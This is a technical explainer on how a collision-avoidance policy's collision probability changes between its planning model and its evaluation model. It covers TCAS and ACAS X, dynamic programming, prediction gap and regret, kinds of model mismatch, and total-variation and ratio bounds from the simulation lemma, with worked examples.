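# When a policy is planned in one model and tested in another: how collision probability changes

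## Background: policies, transition models and collision probability

Collision avoidance is the task of steering a vehicle clear of another when the ordinary means of keeping them apart have failed. It is difficult because a person or an automated system has to choose an action (climb, brake, swerve, do nothing) before knowing the other vehicle's next move. One way to build such a system is to write a probabilistic model of how the vehicles move and have a computer work out the best action for every state they can be in. The resulting rule, which gives an action for each state, is called a policy. Engineers then test the policy, usually in a more detailed simulator, and eventually people fly or drive with it.

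The probability of a collision depends on both the policy and how the vehicles move, so the same policy generally has a different collision probability in the model used to plan it, in the simulator and in the real world. The probability in the simulator or the real world can be several times higher than in the planning model, and it is sometimes lower.

### TCAS and ACAS X

Large airliners carry a last-resort system that warns the pilots about a nearby aircraft and, if the danger grows, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or keep to certain vertical rates. The system in general use is TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, whose logic engineers wrote by hand over decades. At its core, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether the time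 to closest approach and the projected miss distance are both small. If they are, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each after a five-second pilot delay, chooses the direction that gives more separation, and issues the mildest advisory that gives enough. Many further if-then rules surround this core, and changing one can shift both collision risk and alert rate in ways that are hard to predict. The successor to TCAS, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), replaces most of those rules with a numeric table. A computer fills in the table beforehand by optimising against a probabilistic model of encounters, and the onboard system looks up the current situation in it once a second.

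The changeover from TCAS to ACAS X has barely begun. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allows larger turbine aeroplanes to carry ACAS Xa, the version for big aircraft, instead of TCAS, but EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) described the supply of equipment as uncertain. After investigating the mid-air collision over the Potomac River, the NTSB (2026), the US federal accident investigator, recommended requiring ACAS X on new aircraft and retrofitting it to existing ones.

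### A head-on encounter as a Markov decision process

Suppose two aircraft are flying head-on toward each other at constant speed, and only one has a collision avoidance system. *Policy Validation*, a textbook chapter from 2022, describes the situation with four quantities: the equipped aircraft's altitude relative to the intruder, its vertical rate, the current advisory, and the time left until closest approach. These make up the *state*, written s. The system's next *action*, written a, is to advise a climb, advise a descent, or issue no advisory.

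The next state depends partly on chance, since pilots react differently and aircraft drift. The *transition model* T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the system takes action a in state s. A problem of this form, with a cost attached to states and actions, is a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state can still include anything from the past that matters. For example, a pilot who heard "climb" four seconds ago will pull up sooner than one who has just heard it, so *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) includes an advisory variable in the state, with values such as "climb in 4 s".

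In the transition model for the head-on case, the pilot does nothing for five seconds after an advisory, then accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. Without an advisory, the aircraft's vertical acceleration is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 ft/s². The intruder's acceleration is always noise of that kind.

A policy π assigns an action π(s) to each state. It need not come from an optimisation; *Policy Validation* includes a crude one with two thresholds. When the aircraft is within 50 metres of the intruder vertically and within 30 seconds of closest approach, the policy advises a climb if the aircraft is above the intruder and a descent otherwise.

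Policies are judged by their *cost*. In the textbook version, a collision costs 1 and every change of advisory costs 0.01. The word "collision" is used loosely here, since aviation studies normally count near mid-air collisions (NMACs). *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) defines an NMAC as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In the head-on case the horizontal gap always closes, so whether a collision occurs depends only on the vertical distance at closest approach.

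### Why alerts carry a cost

Without a penalty for alerts, the optimal policy would issue one whenever it reduced the risk at all, and pilots would hear advisories constantly. Katz and colleagues point out that needless alerts distract pilots and erode their trust in the system. This problem helped cause the prototypes of the late 1960s and early 1970s to fail. According to EUROCONTROL, they worked in staged encounters but would have produced so many false alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped believing them. TCAS has a milder form of the same problem. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) reported in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures with no collision risk.

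The 2010 report by Kochenderfer and colleagues puts the trade into one formula. The cost of an encounter is

C + λA,

where C is 1 if there was an NMAC and 0 otherwise, A is 1 if there was an alert and 0 otherwise, and λ is the price of an alert relative to an NMAC. Alerting then beats never alerting only if it cuts the probability of an NMAC by more than λ. They set λ to 0.1 for their demonstration and called the choice arbitrary. Since people find it hard to think in relative costs, they suggest working the other way round and picking the λ that delivers the required level of safety.

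The policy with the lowest expected cost is therefore usually not the safest one available, because it accepts some avoidable collision risk to spare pilots unnecessary alerts. Expected cost combines collision risk and alerts into one number, so anyone who wants the collision probability has to compute it separately.

### Dynamic programming: finding the cheapest policy

Listing every possible course of an encounter is hopeless, because the number of courses grows exponentially with time. *Dynamic programming* avoids the list by working backwards from the end. Let J_k(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s with k decisions to go, let c(s, a) be the immediate cost, and start from J_0 = 0. Then

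J_k(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J_{k−1}(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The cost of an action is what it costs now plus the average cost of where it leads, weighted by the transition model. The action with the lowest total goes into the policy table. Once a collision occurs the run is over and no further cost follows.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the recursion. Altitude is divided into cells, the intruder is in cell 0, and a collision happens if the aircraft is also in cell 0 when time runs out. An advised climb moves the aircraft up one cell with probability 0.8 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.2. An advised descent moves it down one cell with the same probabilities. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays where it is with probability 0.8 and drifts one cell up or down with probability 0.1 each. The penalty is 1 for a collision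 and 0.01 for each step under an advisory.

With one step left, an aircraft in cell 0 can climb at an expected cost of 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.21, or do nothing at a cost of 0.8. From cell 1, just above the intruder, climbing costs 0.01 and doing nothing costs 0.1, the chance of drifting back down. Climbing wins in both cells. With two steps left and the aircraft in cell 0, climbing costs

0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.06,

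and doing nothing costs 0.17. Descending is exactly as good as climbing from cell 0, by symmetry, so let the policy climb.

The real calculation works the same way with far more states, and the resulting policy can depend on specific details of the transition model. In the head-on case of the 2010 report, the optimised policy issues no alert in the last few seconds before closest approach, even when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. This is because the modelled pilot takes exactly five seconds to react, so a late alert adds λ to the cost and cannot prevent a collision. If the model gives the pilot some chance of reacting at once, the policy issues late alerts again. Kochenderfer and colleagues explained in 2012 that the model used to produce the actual ACAS X table spreads probability over a wide range of delays to allow for variation among real pilots.

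### Policy evaluation: from a policy to its collision probability

*Policy evaluation* takes the policy as given and computes what to expect from it. Choose any quantity m(s, a) to add up along the way, start from M_0 = 0, and repeat

M_k(s) = m(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) M_{k−1}(s′).

This is the earlier recursion without the minimum, because the policy fixes the action. M_k(s) is the expected total of m over k steps from state s.

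Let m be 1 on collision states and 0 elsewhere, and let a collision end the run. The total of m over a run is then 1 if the run contains a collision and 0 if it does not, so the average total is the probability of a collision. If the run continued after a collision, the recursion would count every step spent in a collision state, and the result could exceed 1. If m is instead 1 for each change of advisory and 0 otherwise, the same recursion gives the expected number of changes.

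The recursion gives a separate collision probability for each starting state. In *Policy Validation*, the optimised policy is quite safe from most states more than 20 seconds before closest approach, but with little time left, even the best policy cannot prevent some collisions because an aircraft's acceleration is limited. A single overall probability therefore requires a distribution of starting states, b(s). It is the average Σ b(s) M(s), with k large enough to cover the whole encounter. When there are too many states for the recursion, engineers estimate the same average from simulated runs.

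In the invented example, the policy climbs twice from cell 0, and a collision occurs only if both attempts fail, so the collision probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The expected cost is 0.06, and the remaining 0.02 comes from the two steps under an advisory.

The recursion for M does not depend on how the policy was produced, so T can be the transition model that the planner used or a different one. If we evaluate the invented policy, unchanged, in a model where an advised climb or descent fails with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, the collision probability becomes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Doubling the chance of failure at each step has quadrupled the chance of a collision. Repeating the optimisation in the new model gives the same action in every cell, so the increase is due to the higher failure rate and not to the choice of policy.

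### Planning model, evaluation model and the real world

The *planning model* is the transition model used to compute the policy. The *evaluation model* is the transition model or simulator in which engineers measure the finished policy's safety. There are good reasons to use separate models, although the same one could be used for both.

Dynamic programming limits the size of the planning model because it has to visit every state, and the number of states multiplies with each new variable. The 2010 head-on model has five variables, including the intruder's vertical rate. Four of them take 21 grid values each and the advisory variable takes 11, which makes 2.14 million states. A desktop computer solves that in seconds. One more variable with 21 values would bring the total to about 45 million, and a realistic encounter has many more variables, such as turns, changes of speed, sensor errors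 and a third aircraft. A simulator can handle these more easily because it generates one run at a time and never has to list every possible state.

*Policy Validation* gives another reason to plan with a simpler model, which would apply even with unlimited computing power. A detailed planning model contains more assumptions that may be wrong, and the optimisation will fit the policy to them. The chapter recommends keeping the planning model fairly simple and making the evaluation model as complex as one can justify. It adds that policies from simpler planning models are often more robust to changes in the evaluation model, though this is a rule of thumb and surely depends on what the simple model leaves out.

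The development of ACAS X followed this pattern. According to the 2012 article, the optimisation took about ten minutes on a single processor thread. The tests used much richer material. The team replayed radar tracks from more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts, and generated artificial encounters from encounter models, which are statistical models, fitted to radar data, of how aircraft come close to each other. They also simulated particular procedures and, for stress testing, a set of unlikely but difficult encounters. The planning model deliberately left some of this out. For instance, it did not explicitly include approaches to parallel runways, because these carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. In the tests, ACAS X issued more advisories during these approaches than TCAS did.

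The real world can differ from the evaluation model as well as from the planning model. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, on the instruction of an air traffic controller who did not know about the advisories. The second crew followed TCAS and also descended, and the collision killed 71 people. The TCAS logic of the time assumed in its projections that pilots would comply, and it did not reverse the second crew's advisory when the first crew did not comply. A simulator in which every pilot complies would not have exposed this weakness, however many encounters it generated. According to EUROCONTROL's guide, there were eight more occurrences in European airspace in the following five years. The next version of TCAS, 7.1, added logic to detect such cases and reverse the advisory.

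## How the gap between planned and measured risk is defined

Comparing planned and measured safety takes some notation. Let P stand for the planning model and E for the evaluation model. Write p_P(π) for the probability that a run under policy π contains a collision in the planning model, and p_E(π) for the same probability in the evaluation model. Let π_P be the policy with the lowest expected cost in the planning model, which is the one that engineers go on to test. Its *predicted risk* is p_P(π_P) and its *measured risk* is p_E(π_P). The *prediction gap* is the difference:

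prediction gap = p_E(π_P) − p_P(π_P).

In the grid example above, the predicted risk was 0.04 and the measured risk 0.16, so the prediction gap was 0.12.

Robotics researchers use similar definitions but differ on whether to keep the sign of the gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, keep the sign of the difference between simulated and real performance. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, take the absolute value, which they call the performance gap. For collisions, the sign is worth keeping because only a positive gap means more collisions than planned.

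Both probabilities must also refer to the same event. The events can easily differ, because planners often build a safety margin into their definition. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011) planned with a conflict zone 1,000 feet in horizontal radius, but tested the result by counting near mid-air collisions at the usual 500 feet. Subtracting the planned conflict probability from the tested near mid-air collision probability would mix the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the definition.

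### Regret

The prediction gap tells us how wrong the forecast was. It doesn't tell us whether a better policy was available. For that, let J_E(π) be the expected total cost of policy π in the evaluation model, and let π_E be the policy that makes this cost as low as possible. Then

regret = J_E(π_P) − J_E(π_E).

The prediction gap compares one policy across two models. Regret, which is never negative, compares two policies in the same model and includes penalties for alerts as well as collisions.

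In the grid example, the regret is zero despite the large prediction gap, because the planned policy is also the best one for the evaluation model. Replanning therefore would not reduce the risk, and lowering it would require making the climbs more reliable.

A policy can have a small prediction gap and still perform badly, so a small gap should not be the goal by itself. Aljalbout and colleagues define the objective of moving a policy from simulation to reality as minimising the performance gap. Taken literally, this would make a system ideal if it never alerted when a collision was otherwise certain, because it would collide every time in both models and the gap would be zero. Presumably nobody intends this, but it shows why regret is also needed.

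The phrase "sim-to-real gap" has at least three meanings in this literature. Liu and colleagues use it for the signed difference in one policy's performance. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines it as regret, although the introduction also uses it for the mismatch between the two environments. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls regret the "optimality gap" and averages it over a range of possible simulators.

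### A worked example: the pilot's delay

Suppose an aircraft is on a certain collision course and the system only has to decide how early to alert. It alerts L seconds before the collision would happen, where L is a whole number. The pilot takes D seconds to respond and avoids the collision if D is at most L. A collision costs 1, and each second of lead costs 0.001, as a stand-in for the disturbance that early alerts cause. The expected cost is therefore

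P(D > L) + 0.001 L.

In the planning model, the pilot takes exactly 5 seconds. A lead shorter than 5 seconds makes a collision certain, and a longer one adds cost without reducing the risk, so the best choice is L = 5. The predicted risk is then 0 and the expected cost is 0.005.

In the evaluation model, the pilot responds with probability 1/6 at each second, starting at the moment of the alert. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer modelled the response to a first advisory this way, and they chose 1/6 so that the average delay would again be 5 seconds. With L = 5, the pilot has six chances to respond in time, at seconds 0 to 5, and the collision happens if all six pass without a response. The measured risk is therefore (5/6)^6 = 0.335, compared with a planned risk of 0.

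Now suppose we plan in the second model. Lengthening the lead from L to L + 1 gives the pilot one more chance, which lowers the collision probability by (5/6)^(L+1) × 1/6. The extra second is worth adding as long as this reduction is more than 0.001, which means (5/6)^(L+1) must be more than 0.006. This condition first fails at L = 28, where the collision probability is (5/6)^29, or about 0.005.

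Testing both policies in both models gives four results:

| Policy | Pilot takes exactly 5 s | Pilot responds with probability 1/6 each second |
|---|---|---|
| Alert 5 s ahead | risk 0, cost 0.005 | risk 0.335, cost 0.340 |
| Alert 28 s ahead | risk 0, cost 0.028 | risk 0.005, cost 0.033 |

The average delay is 5 seconds in both columns, but this gives no protection. The collision risk depends on how often the delay exceeds the lead, so a pilot who responds at once doesn't make up for one who takes ten seconds. More than half the pilots in the second model respond within 3 seconds, faster than the planning model assumes.

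The optimisation makes this worse by removing any safety margin. With a fixed delay of 5 seconds, a sixth second of lead has drawbacks but no benefit, so the best policy allows exactly 5 seconds. If every pilot took 6 seconds, the policy would lead to a collision every time, whereas if every pilot took 4, it would only waste one second of lead.

The harm also depends on which delay the designer wrongly assumes. Planning for a fixed delay when the delay is random has a regret of 0.340 − 0.033 = 0.307. The opposite mistake has a regret of 0.028 − 0.005 = 0.023. A designer choosing between these two policies should prefer the 28-second lead unless they are more than 93% sure that the delay is fixed.

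This second mistake would be easy to miss in a test that counted only collisions, because the measured risk is 0, lower than the predicted 0.005. But the policy alerts 23 seconds earlier than necessary, which makes its cost more than five times what it should be.

The asymmetry in regret partly reflects the penalties. If the penalty for each second of lead were 0.02 instead of 0.001, the best lead in the random model would be 11 seconds. The regret would then be 0.10 for planning for the fixed delay by mistake and 0.12 for planning for the random delay by mistake, so needless alerts would be the slightly worse error. The prediction gaps would still be lopsided, at +0.335 and −0.112.

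The direction of a planning model's error matters as well as its size, and for collisions, optimistic errors are the dangerous ones. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, deliberately made the simulators in all three of their experiments optimistic to test a method that checks policies before deployment. In Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's aircraft simulations, planning for a fixed delay also raised the collision risk when pilots responded at random, though by far less than in this toy example.

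### How the two quantities are related

Regret and prediction gaps are connected by an identity, if we measure the gaps in total cost instead of collision probability. Add and subtract the costs of both policies in the planning model:

regret = [J_E(π_P) − J_P(π_P)] + [J_P(π_P) − J_P(π_E)] + [J_P(π_E) − J_E(π_E)].

The first bracket is how far the planning model underestimated the cost of the chosen policy, and the last is how far it overestimated the cost of the policy that would have been best. The middle bracket can't be positive, because π_P has the lowest cost in the planning model. Regret can therefore be large only if the planning model is far off on the cost of at least one of the two policies. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) uses a similar decomposition to bound the real-world regret of policies trained in simulation.

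The three brackets are 0.335, −0.023 and −0.005 for the designer who planned for the fixed delay. Nearly all the regret comes from the planning model's error about the chosen policy, and testing that policy reveals the error. The brackets are −0.005, −0.307 and 0.335 for the designer who planned for the random delay. That designer's planning model was almost exactly right about the 28-second lead but badly wrong about the 5-second lead, for which it predicted a collision in every third encounter. Testing the finished policy wouldn't reveal this error, because it concerns a policy that nobody built, so someone would have to replan in the evaluation model to find it.

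### Kinds of model mismatch

In the simplest mismatch, the planning model has the right structure but a wrong parameter value. *Policy Validation* gives the example of a planner that limits the aircraft's vertical acceleration to 1 m/s². If the limit is really 0.25 m/s², the aircraft takes longer to reach the advised vertical rate and the policy performs poorly from some states. If it is 1.25 m/s², the policy is slightly safer than planned. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) calls this parametric mismatch and says that most research on moving policies out of simulators concentrates on it, explicitly or not. That focus is understandable, since one can often measure the parameter more accurately or train the policy on a range of values.

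Sometimes no parameter values would be right because the model has the wrong form. For example, no fixed delay can reproduce a random one. The random model's form is questionable too. In that model, a pilot who hasn't responded to an advisory after ten seconds still has a 1/6 probability of responding in the next second, whereas a real pilot who has waited that long has probably missed the advisory or decided against it.

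Two models with the same response probabilities can still produce different policies if they differ in structure. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer built two models of what happens when the system reverses an advisory. In both, the pilot takes up the new advisory with probability 1/4 each second. Until then, the pilot follows no advisory in the simpler model and usually keeps flying the old manoeuvre in the more detailed one. An aircraft that keeps descending toward an intruder needs more time to start climbing, so the policy planned with the detailed model reverses a descent in a wider range of situations.

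A related problem arises when an outcome has zero probability in the planning model. In *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2022) constructed a two-step decision problem in which one of the final states has zero probability during training. If the real transition probabilities can differ from the training ones by more than 0.02, the first action with the best worst case is no longer the action that is optimal in training. Methods that learned only by acting in the training model did not discover this, because they never reached the zero-probability state.

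A planning model may also leave out a variable that affects what happens next. Londner and Moss point out in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* that the pilot models in use ignore encounter geometry and the alerting system's behaviour, although both influence how pilots respond. They warn that simulations with such models can underestimate collision risk.

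Suppose pilots take 2 seconds to respond in half of encounters and 8 seconds in the rest, depending on the geometry. The average is 5 seconds, and a system planned for that average collides half the time. To avoid those collisions, a system that can't tell the encounters apart has to alert 8 seconds ahead every time, for a penalty of 0.008, while one that can tell them apart alerts 2 or 8 seconds ahead as needed, for an average penalty of 0.005. The difference of 0.003 comes from the missing variable, and adjusting the delay parameter can't remove it.

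Other people and vehicles may not react the way the planner modelled them. In the head-on planning model, the intruder's acceleration is random noise whatever the equipped aircraft does. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated humans in robotics usually follow preset motion patterns with a few basic reactions, and that a policy can learn to exploit errors in this simulated behaviour. A robot might learn to drive straight at pedestrians because the simulated ones always step aside. Reactions are harder to model than friction or engine power because they depend on the policy. Drivers who learn that a certain car always yields may start cutting in front of it, so data collected before the car was on the road may no longer be accurate.

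The model of sensor noise can be wrong even when the transition model is perfect. The policy then has the right action for every state but chooses an action for the wrong state. According to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), simulators mostly give the policy ideal observations, while real observations are missing information. Aljalbout and colleagues add that when simulators do include noise, it is often Gaussian with a fixed variance, whereas real errors depend on the situation and persist over time.

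The probability of a collision depends on how long errors persist. In the earlier example, the pilot takes exactly 5 seconds and the system alerts when its reading of the time left is 5 seconds or less. Suppose the reading is equally likely to be one second too high or one second too low. If a new error occurs every second, the system has two chances to alert in time, at 6 seconds and at 5, and a quarter of encounters end in a collision. If the error stays the same throughout an encounter, half do. The error has the same size and an average of zero in both cases.

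Finally, the evaluation may begin from different states. The textbook's optimised policy had 3 collisions in 10,000 simulated runs that started 40 seconds before closest approach. With the same policy and transition model, *Policy Validation* reports 246 collisions in 50,000 runs that started at 20 seconds, about sixteen times the rate. Dynamic programming finds the best action for each state separately, so the policy remains optimal however often each starting state occurs, and the regret is zero even when the prediction gap is large. A method that only optimises average performance over sampled starting states doesn't have this guarantee. Tangri and Calliess's measure of simulator quality separates errors in the starting distribution, which count once, from errors in the transitions, which can accumulate at every step.

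Real cases usually combine several of these, and how a difference is classified depends on how one defines the model. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a set of benchmarks for traffic-light controllers, has a separate category for differences between the action a policy requests and the action carried out. A pilot's delay would fit that category, but in the aircraft models above it is part of the transition model, because the state records which advisory the pilot is responding to.

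### Sampling error and wrong cost functions

Sampling error can look like mismatch. Measured risk is a fixed number for a given policy and evaluation model, but engineers usually have to estimate it from simulated runs, and three collisions in 10,000 runs could easily have been one or six. More runs reduce this uncertainty but not the mismatch. A million runs in an unrealistic simulator give a more precise estimate of the risk in that simulator, which may still differ from the real risk.

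The other is a wrong cost function, which misstates what people want rather than how vehicles move. In the pilot example with random delays, raising the penalty per second of lead from 0.001 to 0.02 shortens the best lead from 28 seconds to 11 and raises the collision probability from 0.005 to 0.112. If the planning model is correct, it predicts both collision probabilities exactly. If the higher penalty is a mistake, the system is much more dangerous than its owners wanted, but the prediction gap and the regret calculated with that penalty are both zero.

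*Sim2Signal* makes a similar distinction. Two environments that differ in observations, actions or transitions can still be compared because they share a measure of performance, but a difference in reward, which is cost with the sign reversed, changes the measure itself. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, count it as a reward gap when a delayed action leads to a different outcome and therefore a different score, even though the cost function may be sound and the transition model at fault. One way to check is to score the same recorded run with both cost functions. The vehicles' movements are then identical, so any difference in score comes from the cost functions.

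## How far collision probability can move when the model changes

If we know how far apart two models are, we can bound how much a policy's collision probability changes between them without running any simulations. Some bounds apply to the difference between the two probabilities and others to their ratio. The ratio usually matters more for events as rare as collisions, but bounding it requires stronger assumptions. In what follows, the same policy runs in both models from the same distribution of starting states, for at most T steps.

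### Total variation distance

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. For a finite list of outcomes, the overlap of the distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and the distance is one minus the overlap. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

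In the grid example, an advised climb succeeds with probability 0.8 in the planning model and 0.6 in the evaluation model. The two outcome distributions overlap by 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the distance between them is 0.2.

The distance also measures how easily an observer can tell the distributions apart. Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose which distribution produces an outcome, and an observer who sees only the outcome guesses which one it was. The best guesser is right with probability one half plus half the distance. For the climb, this probability is 60%. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) shows this result for runs of two models.

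### From one step to a whole run

Suppose that in every state, the planning and evaluation models' next-state distributions for the policy's action are at most δ apart. Consider many pairs of runs, where both runs in a pair start in the same state, but one is in the planning model and the other is in the evaluation model.

The next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − δ, so we can arrange the random draws so that at least this share of the pairs move to the same next state. The same is true at the next step for the pairs that are still together. After T steps, at least (1 − δ)^T of the pairs have never separated. Such a pair has collided in both models or in neither, so only the separated pairs can make the collision probabilities differ:

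|p_E(π) − p_P(π)| ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^T.

In the grid example, δ is 0.2 and T is 2, so the collision probability can change by at most 0.36. The actual change was 0.12. If the starting distributions also differ, by δ₀, the limit becomes 1 − (1 − δ₀)(1 − δ)^T.

Bian and Abate prove the same limit for any event that is settled within T steps. Their result also covers models with different sets of states, as long as the states can be matched up. This is useful because planners often divide continuous quantities such as altitude into cells. Their example is a weather model for a resort, where the chance of rain depends on humidity. They divided humidity into 1,000 intervals and calculated a probability of 0.365437 for two rainy days in a row within the next three days. By their theorem, this is within 0.003 of the probability for continuous humidity. The exact probability was 0.365845, so the actual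 error was about a seventh of that bound.

Some earlier work used a looser definition of closeness that compares only the probabilities of reaching whole groups of matched states. Bian and Abate give a counterexample in which each state in a chain is almost the same as its neighbour, but the two ends behave in opposite ways. The looser definition puts the whole chain in one group, so two starting states can pass the test with an arbitrarily small error even though one is certain to reach a target within two steps and the other never reaches it.

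### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning researchers call results of this type simulation lemmas. Kearns and Singh proved the original in 2002, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They were designing an algorithm that learns a model by trying actions, and needed to know how accurate the model had to be before the algorithm could plan with it.

The usual modern version grows in proportion to the one-step error. For collision probability, it amounts to a limit of Tδ. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the standard proof adds a new error at every step as if no earlier error had happened. In terms of the pairs, it counts some of them as separating more than once. For long runs the limit rises above 1, where it is useless. By tracking the overlap instead, Lobel and Parr obtain the factor (1 − δ)^T. For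 40 steps the two limits compare as follows:

| One-step distance δ | Linear limit, Tδ | Tight limit, 1 − (1 − δ)^T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.87 |

Lobel and Parr state their main result for total reward with a discount factor γ, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total is at most 1/(1 − γ). If the two models differ only in their transitions, the old limit on the difference in total reward is γδ/(1 − γ)² and the new one is

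1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the total can be at most 100. The old limit is 99, which therefore rules out almost nothing, and the new limit is about 50. The two limits agree for very small errors.

A two-state example proves that the new limit cannot be improved. Both models have a safe state and a collision state. In the first model, each state always leads back to itself. In the second, the safe state leads to the collision state with probability δ at each step, and the collision state is permanent. For a run of T steps that starts in the safe state, the collision probability is 0 in the first model and 1 − (1 − δ)^T in the second, so the difference equals the limit. Bian and Abate had used an equivalent pair of models in 2017.

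*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the bound's tightness that better guarantees have to come from training simulators differently, not from sharper analysis. That is true if δ is all we know about the mismatch, but if we also know where the errors are, sharper analysis can give much better guarantees.

### Which errors matter

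An exact formula for the prediction gap exists. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give it for total reward, and for collisions it becomes

p_E(π) − p_P(π) = Σ_t E[ Σ_{s′} (T_E(s_t, a_t, s′) − T_P(s_t, a_t, s′)) M_P(s′) ].

T_E and T_P are the transition models used for evaluation and planning, and the average E[ ] is over runs in the evaluation model. M_P(s′) is the probability, in the planning model, that a run in s′ collides there or later. At each step, the formula weights the difference between the two models' probabilities for each next state s′ by M_P(s′).

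In the grid example, the probability that the aircraft is still in cell 0 after the first climb is 0.2 higher in the evaluation model than in the planning model. The planning model's collision probability from cell 0 is 0.2, so this difference contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the prediction gap. In the evaluation model, the aircraft starts the second climb in cell 0 with probability 0.4. That climb is 0.2 more likely to fail than planned, and failure means a certain collision, so this contributes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The total prediction gap is 0.12.

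An error in the planning model doesn't affect the predicted collision probability if it occurs in states the policy never reaches, or if it only shifts probability between equally dangerous states. For example, a model can be completely wrong about how aircraft fly after they have passed each other and still predict the collision probability exactly. Errors like these can make two models far apart in total variation.

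The formula also keeps the sign of each error, so optimistic and pessimistic errors can cancel. Tangri and Calliess apply a version of it to a safety cost that must stay below a limit. In their analysis, the gap between simulation and reality makes a policy harder to certify only if the simulator is optimistic.

### From prediction error to regret

By the three-bracket identity in the previous section, regret is at most the cost error for the planned policy plus the cost error for the best policy, and so at most twice the larger of the two. Lobel and Parr use the same argument. If the total cost of a run lies between 0 and C, each error is at most C(1 − (1 − δ)^T), so

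regret ≤ 2C(1 − (1 − δ)^T).

Unlike the limit for a single policy, this requires δ to cover the best policy's actions too, including those that the planned policy never takes.

The factor of two can be necessary. Suppose a planner chooses between two escape manoeuvres with predicted collision probabilities of 0.100 and 0.101, and picks the lower. If the true probabilities are 0.150 and 0.051, each prediction is off by 0.05, and the regret is 0.099, nearly twice that.

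In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) apply the simulation lemma twice in this way to policies planned in a learned model. Their limit depends on the model's average error in the situations that the two policies visit, rather than on its largest error anywhere. Since neither policy is known during data collection, they replace both with an exploration policy that seeks out the model's largest errors. This is a reason to collect more data in the environments that the model predicts worst.

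Large errors do not have to cause regret. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) shows that the error in the predicted cost difference between two policies equals the difference between their individual errors. A model that underestimates the cost of every policy by the same amount therefore still ranks them correctly. But planning tends to select policies whose cost the model underestimates, so it is not safe to assume that the errors are equal.

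### Why absolute limits fail for rare collisions

With a one-step distance of 0.01 over 40 steps, the collision probability can change by up to 0.33. This bound might be good enough for a policy that collides in half of its runs. But if the predicted risk is 0.0001, the measured risk could be from 0 to about 0.33, which is more than 3,000 times the prediction.

To guarantee that a risk of 0.0001 at most doubles, δ would have to be about 0.0000025. Checking from data that δ is this small is infeasible, because estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of that size would take about 40 billion independent observations for each state.

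Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, note that relative error is usually what matters for rare events. An error of 0.001 is negligible for a risk of 0.3 but is ten times as large as a risk of 0.0001.

### Limiting the ratio

Suppose no transition is more than e^η times as likely in the evaluation model as in the planning model. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so no run of T steps can be more than e^(ηT) times as likely. The collision probability is the sum over all runs that contain a collision, which gives

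p_E(π) ≤ e^(ηT) p_P(π).

With η = 0.05 and T = 40, the factor is e² = 7.4, so a predicted risk of 0.0001 can rise to at most 0.00074. Models that meet this condition can still be 0.049 apart in total variation at each step. If we knew only that distance, the limit on the change in collision probability would be 0.86.

In the grid example, each failure is twice as likely and a collision requires two failures, so the collision probability can rise by at most a factor of four, which is exactly how much it rose.

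The ratio condition is demanding, however. With η = 0.05, a transition with a planned probability of 0.001 can have a true probability of at most 0.00105, whereas a limit of 0.01 on total variation distance would allow 0.011. The condition is hardest to check for the rarest transitions, because there is so little data on them.

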